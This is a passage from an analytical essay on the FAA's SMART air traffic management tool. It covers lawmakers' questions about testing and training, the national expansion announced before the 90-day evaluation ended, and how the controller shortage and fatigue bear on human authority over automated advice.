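The airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, told NPR that SMART could improve safety, capacity and efficiency. It welcomed the project as one of the FAA's boldest in decades but said the work was at an early stage. Dave Riley, a controller who retired in 2020, expected SMART to be "another tool in the toolbox" and doubted it would do much about the staffing shortage.

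NATCA said it couldn't judge SMART's effect on controllers because it had no part in developing or introducing the tool. Even if SMART's main users are traffic managers, it is odd that the FAA left controllers out after STARS had shown how expensive that could be. Staff at the facilities that receive SMART's recommendations know things about their airspace that may not be in any of the 200 data streams.

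On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a sceptic, had already said a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries.

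The FAA's November announcement didn't answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. A 90-day evaluation that began at launch would have run until about 20 December, but the FAA announced the national expansion after 50 days. Expanding early is less alarming than it would be for software that issued clearances, because managers can decline SMART's advice and controllers still separate the aircraft. It still sets a poor precedent, because a trial is of little use if the agency expands the system before the trial ends.

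### What the shortage has changed

The FAA has so far responded to the shortage mainly with more hiring, longer hours and fewer flights, rather than by giving software authority. When Newark didn't have enough controllers, the FAA limited traffic, which it could do immediately and safely. An automatic separation system would have needed years of development and evidence.

A shortage can even slow automation. Experienced controllers have to test new systems, and everyone who will use them needs time off the schedule for training. FAA officials told GAO that facilities may be reluctant to release experienced people to teach at the academy. Facilities would probably be just as reluctant to release them for a long software trial.

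The pressure could grow if hiring keeps falling short and airlines become less willing to accept limits on flights. A system like ARGOS, which would handle only simple traffic, might then become more attractive because it could free controllers for busier sectors. The FAA's experience so far modestly supports the view that human authority is a durable check, since it has survived years of shortage. But the agency has never had an approved system ready to take over, so it has not yet had to choose whether to give up that authority.

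Controllers could also lose authority to software without anyone deciding to transfer it. A tired controller on a sixth consecutive shift has less attention for checking the software's suggestions, and the FAA's plan to add an hour of handling traffic to each shift could make this worse unless the new schedules also reduce fatigue. SMART's recommendations are fairly well protected because several people review them in advance. The risk is greater with tools that advise a controller on separation during a busy shift.
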